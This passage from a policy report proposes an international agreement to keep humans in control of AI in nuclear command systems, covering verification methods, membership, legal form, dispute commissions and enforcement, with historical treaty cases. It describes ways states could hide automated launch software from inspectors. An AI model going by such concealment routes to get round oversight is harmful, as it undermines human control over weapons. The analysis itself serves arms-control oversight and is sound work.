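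| Taps on traffic between chips | Many chips that work together | One chip may do all the work |

Random checks on chips are also unlikely to catch small violations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calculates that testing one chip in a thousand would give a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. If a state needs only one compromised chip, the chance of finding it is 0.1 per cent.

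Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not work at small scale. They think chip security features and network taps might still help with small deployments of advanced models, but sensors probably would not. The methods could therefore help if an intelligence agency used a large language model running in a big data centre to brief nuclear commanders. Even then, inspectors would have to find a few nuclear summaries among millions of ordinary requests, so the agreement should not rely on these methods.

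### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

Inspectors could interview duty officers separately to learn what they cannot learn from the equipment, such as what the officers do when the AI reports an attack. If the host has declared that an analyst always checks the image, but three officers describe a screen with no image on it, the inspectors have found a discrepancy. The host could limit the questions to procedures to keep technical details secret. It could also coach the officers or send a security official to sit beside them, so the agreement should guarantee private interviews.

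Whistleblowers could report violations that inspectors would not think to look for. In 1989 a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. An AI agreement could require each state to protect people who report violations to an international office. This would do little to protect people in a country that treats any disclosure about nuclear forces as treason.

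Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They doubt that it would work well for small-scale AI, which needs only a few people. In nuclear forces, how many people know would depend on the violation. Every officer at a warning centre would know if it had stopped checking the AI's alarms, but perhaps ten people would know if a few programmers had added a hidden launch function. Interviews and whistleblowers are therefore better suited to checking how officers work than to finding secret code.

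National intelligence agencies would look for undeclared systems whatever the treaty's terms. They can recruit insiders, intercept messages and track contractors' purchases and hiring. A cheating state would respond by dividing the work among small teams and planting false clues. Even if a government risks its source by presenting the evidence, other parties may not believe it.

The agreement would need to settle a conflict between spying and the proposed limits on cyberattacks. An intelligence agency might break into a rival's command network only to check what software it runs, but the rival could mistake this for preparation for an attack. The agreement could repeat New START's protection of satellites and other remote sensors but rule out hacking into nuclear command systems as a way to verify compliance, although governments might continue to do it.

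### The best check for each clause

The ratings below assume that states allow the visits and interviews described here. "High" means others would probably discover a violation before it did much harm, and "low" means a careful cheat would probably not be caught.

| Clause | Best available check | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A person authorises every launch order | Dummy order and wiring inspection at a randomly chosen launch centre | Medium in peacetime, low in a crisis |
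| No automatic retaliation, and no software that raises alert levels or passes on launch authority | Observed exercises, supported by intelligence | Low, because a hidden system could stay switched off until a war |
| No claim or threat to have automated launch | The state's own public statements | High |
| AI for warning is physically separate from launch systems | Inspection of one-way links, with seals between visits | Medium at declared sites, low in a crisis |
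| Two types of sensor confirm an attack, and one warning path works without AI | Exercise with a false alarm and with the AI switched off | Medium |
| Leaders get a minimum time to decide, or any time that AI saves | Timed exercises | Low, because leaders may act differently in a real crisis |
| Officers train for AI failures | Private interviews and observed exercises | Medium |
| No new AI functions without notice, or a freeze on present ones | Random comparison of software with sealed fingerprints or copies | Low to medium for declared systems, none for undeclared ones |
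| No transfer of nuclear command software | Intelligence on contractors and foreign engineers | Low |
| No AI attack on nuclear command systems without human authorisation | Sealed logs, opened after an incident | Low |
| No crewless vehicles that carry nuclear weapons | Satellites and visits to bases | Medium to high, because the vehicles are physical objects |
| Accurate declarations of functions and tests | Random inspections and tests on agreed scenarios | Medium for declared systems, none for undeclared ones |
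| Prompt reports of malfunctions | Observation of forces, whistleblowers and intelligence | Medium if forces visibly react, otherwise low |

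## Membership, legal form and response to violations

Detecting a violation would not be enough to end it, because no court can make a nuclear power delete a program. The violator's response would depend on its legal commitments, what it stood to lose and who else had joined the agreement.

### Two, five, nine or everyone

| Members | Likely forum | Main obstacle | What non-members could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
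| United States and China | Summits and the new AI dialogue | China breaks off talks over Taiwan and trade | Russia could automate more of its forces, and the United States might want to follow |
| The five nuclear-weapon states | Their existing consultations, known as the P5 process | Russia will not separate arms control from its wider quarrel with the West | India and Pakistan, which have the least warning time, would stay free |
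| All nine nuclear-armed states | The Conference on Disarmament, or a new conference | North Korea's status and Israel's silence about its weapons | Little, apart from supplying software |
| Every state | The UN General Assembly or a special conference | The nuclear-armed states would probably stay away | Nearly everything, if they did |

A deal between the United States and China would need the fewest signatures, and the two have already agreed on a sentence about human control. But neither country can run a slow command system for one rival and a fast one for another. American satellites watch for Russian missiles as well as Chinese ones, so if the United States promised China that it would deliberate longer, the promise would also bind the president during a Russian attack, even though Russia had made no such promise. The US government has raised the same problem about treaties with Russia.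 *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control* (DiNanno, 2026), delivered to the Conference on Disarmament the day after New START expired, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate".

A narrower promise would avoid this difficulty. The United States could assure China that software will never order a launch, and would not have to give up anything it needs against Russia to do so.

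Talks between the United States and China have been fragile. Officials discussed nuclear weapons in November 2023 but did not continue the dialogue (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). China suspended the talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Adding Russia would bring in the other large arsenal. After the Shenzhen summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three governments would keep coordinating at working level, according to The Korea Times. That coordination could give them a place to start.

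The consultations among the five nuclear-weapon states are the most suitable existing forum. China coordinated them from August 2024 to August 2025 and has led work on two editions of a shared glossary of nuclear terms, according to its State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). A third edition could define "human control". Because the forum includes Britain and France, using it would also meet a demand that Russia made when it suspended New START. But Russia now refuses to discuss arms control separately from its overall relations with the United States, and its deputy foreign minister said in February 2026 that talks would need "far-reaching shifts" in American policy.

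India and Pakistan would remain outside the agreement. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command system soon, so India might give up little by joining today. However, India plans against both China and Pakistan, and would be reluctant to accept limits that Pakistan had not.

All nine nuclear-armed states belong to the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus and has not completed a treaty since the test ban talks of 1996. The other eight would have to negotiate with North Korea without seeming to accept it as a legitimate nuclear power. Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, could sign a treaty whose duties applied to "any party that has nuclear weapons", since it would not have to say whether it was such a party. The yearly declaration would be harder, because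 Israel would have to either reveal its arsenal or falsely report that it had none.

A treaty open to all countries would be mostly symbolic if the nuclear-armed states did not join, but other countries have some influence over those states' systems. Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, hosts an American early-warning radar, and companies in many countries supply chips and software. Their governments could refuse to help automate a launch, though a US ally is unlikely to defy the United States over a warning radar.

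### What Beijing, Washington and the smaller states object to

China usually objects that its arsenal is much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said in February that China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage". Beijing says the countries with the largest arsenals bear a "special and primary" responsibility to cut first, an argument it has used to avoid serious talks, according to Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper*.

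This is a reasonable argument against equal limits on warheads, but it hardly applies to human control. Requiring a person to authorise each launch is no harder for a country with 600 warheads than for one with 5,000. The argument is stronger against declarations, because information that helps an enemy disable weapons is more dangerous to a country that has fewer of them. China's white paper calls for voluntary transparency and gives priority to openness about intentions and policies. China might therefore publish a doctrine on nuclear AI but refuse to list the functions it has automated.

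American opposition to global AI governance is another obstacle, because the Trump administration wants to win what it calls a race for AI dominance. A nuclear agreement could avoid some of this opposition if it did not create an AI agency or regulate commercial models. Negotiators could present limits on launch software as nuclear arms control, which the administration says it wants. DiNanno told the Conference that a treaty limiting nuclear weapons "can come only from negotiation among sovereign nuclear weapon states". Perry World House suggests that cooperation may have better prospects on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field.

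DiNanno's position would leave out more than 180 countries whose people would also suffer in a nuclear war. These countries cannot check how far the nuclear-armed states have automated their nuclear weapons systems, and the Observer Research Foundation notes that this uncertainty complicates promises to protect them. China says the UN should play a pivotal role in rules for new technologies, so it may share their objection to restricted membership, at least in public.

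The nuclear-armed states could negotiate among themselves but let other governments comment on drafts, read public versions of the declarations and attend reviews. The other governments would have no veto, which makes the arrangement acceptable to the nuclear-armed states. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research could provide technical support. Its new centre on AI and security has funding from all five nuclear-weapon states, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026).

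### The consensus test in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after five days in Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The convention, which contains the ban on blinding lasers, has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

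Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the week. He favours a treaty, but his account shows in unusual detail how the text became weaker:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, brackets marked all its main terms as disputed, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
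- On Friday afternoon, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone could define.
- Overnight, this became a plain protocol, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, Russia's objections had removed both, and the states would only "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

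According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, says a binding treaty is still possible. But any party can also block such a treaty. The majority had made repeated concessions without obtaining a firm commitment in return.

Campaigners often respond to a veto by moving negotiations out of the forum where it was cast. Governments did this with cluster munitions and adopted a ban in 2008, as Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* notes. That ban was useful even without the largest military powers, because many of the countries that joined owned cluster munitions or could have bought them. But only nine states have nuclear command systems, so a treaty that none of them joined would not limit any existing system.

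Negotiators therefore have to accept vetoes from the states they want to bind, but they can limit their effect. The conventional weapons treaty lets a country join by accepting only two of its protocols. A nuclear AI agreement could similarly have a short core, such as the ban on software that orders launches, and optional protocols on declarations, exercises and inspections. Russia could then refuse inspections without stopping the United States and China from accepting them. But many states might sign only the core.

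### Treaty, pledge or parallel laws

| Form | Speed | Durability | American approval | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified treaty | Usually years | Binds later leaders unless their country withdraws | Two-thirds of senators present | Slow, except for technical annexes |
| Political pledge | Days or months | A leader can drop it at any time | None | Easy |
| Parallel national laws | Months or years | Each country can repeal its own | Ordinary legislation | Easy, but the laws may drift apart |

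The main argument for a pledge is that it can be made quickly. In September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps eight days later. For a treaty, the two governments would first have had to agree on definitions and inspections, and the Soviet Union dissolved before the end of the year.

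DiNanno uses the same pledges to show why promises without legal force are dangerous. He says the United States kept its side and Russia disregarded its own. This is too sweeping, since outside estimates suggest that Moscow eliminated most of its shorter-range weapons. But Russia later modernised the forces it kept, and there were no inspections to settle whether it had complied, which would be even easier to dispute with a pledge about software.

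A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present in the US Senate, so a minority can stop it for reasons unrelated to its contents. The Senate never approved the SALT II treaty of 1979, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing. Senators can also attach conditions. When they approved New START, they required the government to seek a further agreement on shorter-range weapons. No president obtained one, and in 2026 DiNanno cited the gap as a fundamental flaw in the treaty. Senators asked to approve limits on AI could demand that China join or that Russia give up Poseidon.

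Congress approved the Interim Agreement of 1972 by an ordinary majority in each house, so the agreement did not need the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty. Congress could approve an AI agreement the same way, although senators who wanted a treaty would object.

National laws would be the easiest form for an American government that dislikes international rules to accept. Section 1638 already covers part of the subject, and the UN resolution asks other nuclear-weapon states to publish their policies. Each country could pass the same ban on software that orders launches. These laws would be more effective in countries where courts, legislators and journalists can challenge the armed forces. In China or Russia, a leader who wanted an automatic system could probably change the law or ignore it, and foreign governments would have no treaty to invoke.

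Legal force also guarantees less than it seems to. In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. On 11 February 2026, six days after the treaty ended, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did. An informal promise had so far outlasted the treaty because neither side had yet seen an advantage in breaking it.

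A mix of legal forms would suit AI best. The ban on launch by software should be in a treaty, because it needs no updating and should outlast the leaders who sign it. Governments could start with a political agreement on testing standards and exercise rules, since they will probably want to revise these every year or two.

### A commission for disputes

American–Soviet arms treaties had no international agency to judge violations. Each side examined the evidence for itself and raised concerns in a joint commission. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission consisted of a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation from each country, and could not impose sanctions. Its usefulness depended on the two governments. Everard explains in *Arms Control Discourse* that the commission was active under Jimmy Carter, but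 that in Reagan's first term his administration gave it a much smaller role.

Its best-known case was the Krasnoyarsk radar, which broke the treaty's rule that early-warning radars must stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes how the United States raised the violation in the commission in 1983. Three members of Congress visited the site in 1987. Soviet representatives eventually had to admit in the commission that the radar would be poor at tracking objects in space, which they had claimed was its purpose.

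The Soviet diplomat Viktor Karpov then suggested restricting the radar's beam with electronic or physical baffles and letting Americans inspect the result, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The United States insisted on demolition, and Gorbachev agreed in September 1989. The process took six years, even though the radar had little military value and both sides knew what the building was and where it stood. In a dispute about software, they might not agree that the program existed.

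A commission can also relax a rule when both sides want to. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, essentially an existing missile with several warheads instead of one. START I normally required a new type of missile to look different from the old one, but the RS-24 did not. The treaty's commission agreed that a red-painted box on the front of the missile's container would be a sufficient difference. An AI commission would need the same flexibility when a harmless update technically created a new function, though governments could also use that flexibility to excuse a dangerous update.

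The 1987 INF Treaty also had a commission, but it could not prevent the treaty's collapse. The treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States complained about a Russian cruise missile privately in 2013, then publicly in 2014. The commission did not meet to discuss the details until late 2016. The United States publicly named the missile, the 9M729, in late 2017 and explained the alleged violation a year later. It gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

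The alleged violation exploited a rule that let a country test a missile intended for ships or aircraft to a long range from a fixed launcher on land. The country could not then put the same missile on a mobile launcher, but the United States concluded that Russia had done so. Russia said the long-range tests had used a different missile, and accused the United States of violations involving drones and missile-defence launchers. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so nobody could compare the missiles. A state could exploit a similar rule in an AI treaty by testing automatic launch software in a conventional missile unit, where the treaty allowed it, and then installing the software in a nuclear one.

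Podvig and Woolf think a settlement was harder to reach because the United States kept its evidence secret and the commission was used late, although neither government was strongly committed to the treaty by the end. An AI agreement could require its commission to meet within 30 days of a complaint, and require the accuser to name the system and the article it allegedly violates. The accuser would give up valuable secrecy by doing so, because its evidence might come from an agent in a small team of programmers, and naming the system could expose that person.

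The agreement should also let a state correct a problem without admitting a violation. The Obama administration apparently made detailed talks on the 9M729 missile depend on Russia admitting the violation. By contrast, the Soviet Union fixed some earlier problems under the INF Treaty without admitting any violation, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. A defence ministry would find it easier to back down if it could blame a software error.

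### Annexes and reviews

The commission would also maintain technical annexes containing whatever is likely to change, such as the list of covered functions, the declaration form and the approved methods for fingerprinting software. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, technical changes of this kind are approved without a new round of ratification if the Executive Council recommends them and no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, all the parties decide. In November 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's lists, about a year after the first proposal.

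The quick procedure should not cover the human-control clause, because a government could then try to weaken it as a "technical" matter. The US Senate would also resist a procedure that let officials accept important new limits without its consent. A sensible rule would let the annex name new kinds of software under an existing function, but require ratification for a new function.

Regular reviews would give the parties a deadline for settling arguments, but a compliance dispute can take over the meeting. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, contains the American instructions for the ABM Treaty's third five-year review. The delegation was to press for the demolition of two Soviet radars and put the American position on record, but not to negotiate on the outstanding disputes. Engineers who wanted to update a definition would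 achieve little at such a meeting. The parties to an AI agreement should therefore hold technical reviews separately and continue them during a dispute.

### Entry into force and withdrawal

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force. Its negotiators listed 44 countries with nuclear reactors or research programmes, all of which must ratify it first. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, although China says in its white paper that it supports early entry into force.

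DiNanno accused China in February of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling the explosion to hide it from seismic sensors. The treaty would let a party request an on-site inspection in such a case, but it is not yet in force.

An AI treaty that needed all nine nuclear-armed states would give each of them, including North Korea, the power to stop it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty used a better rule. It took effect in 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries had ratified it, and China and France joined in 1992. An AI treaty could start with its two or three most important members in the same way:

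> This agreement enters into force when the United States, Russia and China have ratified it. Any other state may make its ratification conditional on ratification by a state it names.

India could then ratify on condition that Pakistan did, and Pakistan could set the same condition for India. Once both had ratified, both conditions would be met, so neither would be bound before the other. If Russia refused to take part, the United States and China could still agree to apply the treaty between themselves.

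The withdrawal clause needs different terms from those in missile treaties, which usually required six months' notice. That gave the other side time to prepare while the departing state built or deployed new weapons, but a state leaving an AI agreement could have its software ready on the day the notice expired. A longer notice period, perhaps a year, would help diplomacy more than military preparation, and the parties should have to meet in the commission during that time.

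Some duties should continue even if the treaty collapses. Russia's launch notices, for example, came under a separate 1988 agreement, so they did not depend on New START. After Russia suspended its participation, New START amounted to good-faith promises to stay within its numerical limits, according to the Russian International Affairs Council. Its expiry then ended the commission too. Reports of AI malfunctions should therefore come under a separate agreement with no expiry date, so that a government angry about something else has less reason to end them.

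### When the violator has nuclear weapons

The UN Security Council cannot punish any of the five nuclear-weapon states, because each has a veto. Bombing a nuclear command post to enforce a treaty would risk the war the treaty was meant to prevent. Economic sanctions are possible, but heavy ones have not made Russia end its war in Ukraine. Some members of the US House Armed Services Committee argued in 2023 that agreements nobody can enforce "do nothing to enhance U.S. security".

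The Krasnoyarsk case is the best evidence that pressure can end a treaty violation. American officials told Moscow that no new strategic arms treaty was possible while the radar stood, and Gorbachev wanted one. Stefanovich (2020), in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, adds that the Soviet Union wanted to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty, since an American withdrawal would have removed the treaty's limits on Reagan's missile defences. The pressure worked because the Soviet Union valued the agreements it might lose. Pressure failed in 2023, when the United States answered Russia's suspension of New START by withholding its own data. Russia wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine, and valued that more than data about American missiles.

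A realistic response would therefore start with a private question and a meeting of the commission. If the violation continued, the other parties could publish what they knew and stop sharing information of similar value. They could also withhold something the violator wanted, such as a trade concession or a new arms agreement. Withdrawal would come last, because it would free the violator from every other duty.

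The accusing state might also want to match the violation. DiNanno defends the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty by quoting the strategist Fred Iklé, who wrote in 1961 that what counts is whether the violator "stands to gain in the end". DiNanno says that American missiles of the ranges the treaty banned are now close to deployment. Matching a missile can deprive the violator of its advantage, but copying an automatic launch system would only add a second machine that could start a war by mistake.

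Podvig and Woolf note that American–Russian treaties were designed to survive a serious violation and leave time for a response. For nuclear AI, that mostly means forces and communications that can survive an attack, so that leaders need not launch sooner because an enemy has become faster. The treaty could also specify which obligations a country may suspend if another violates the agreement. Data exchanges, visits and limits on sharing software with allies are suitable, because the violator loses something when they are suspended. The rule that a person must authorise every launch should stay in force whatever the other side does, since it protects the country that follows it from its own mistakes.
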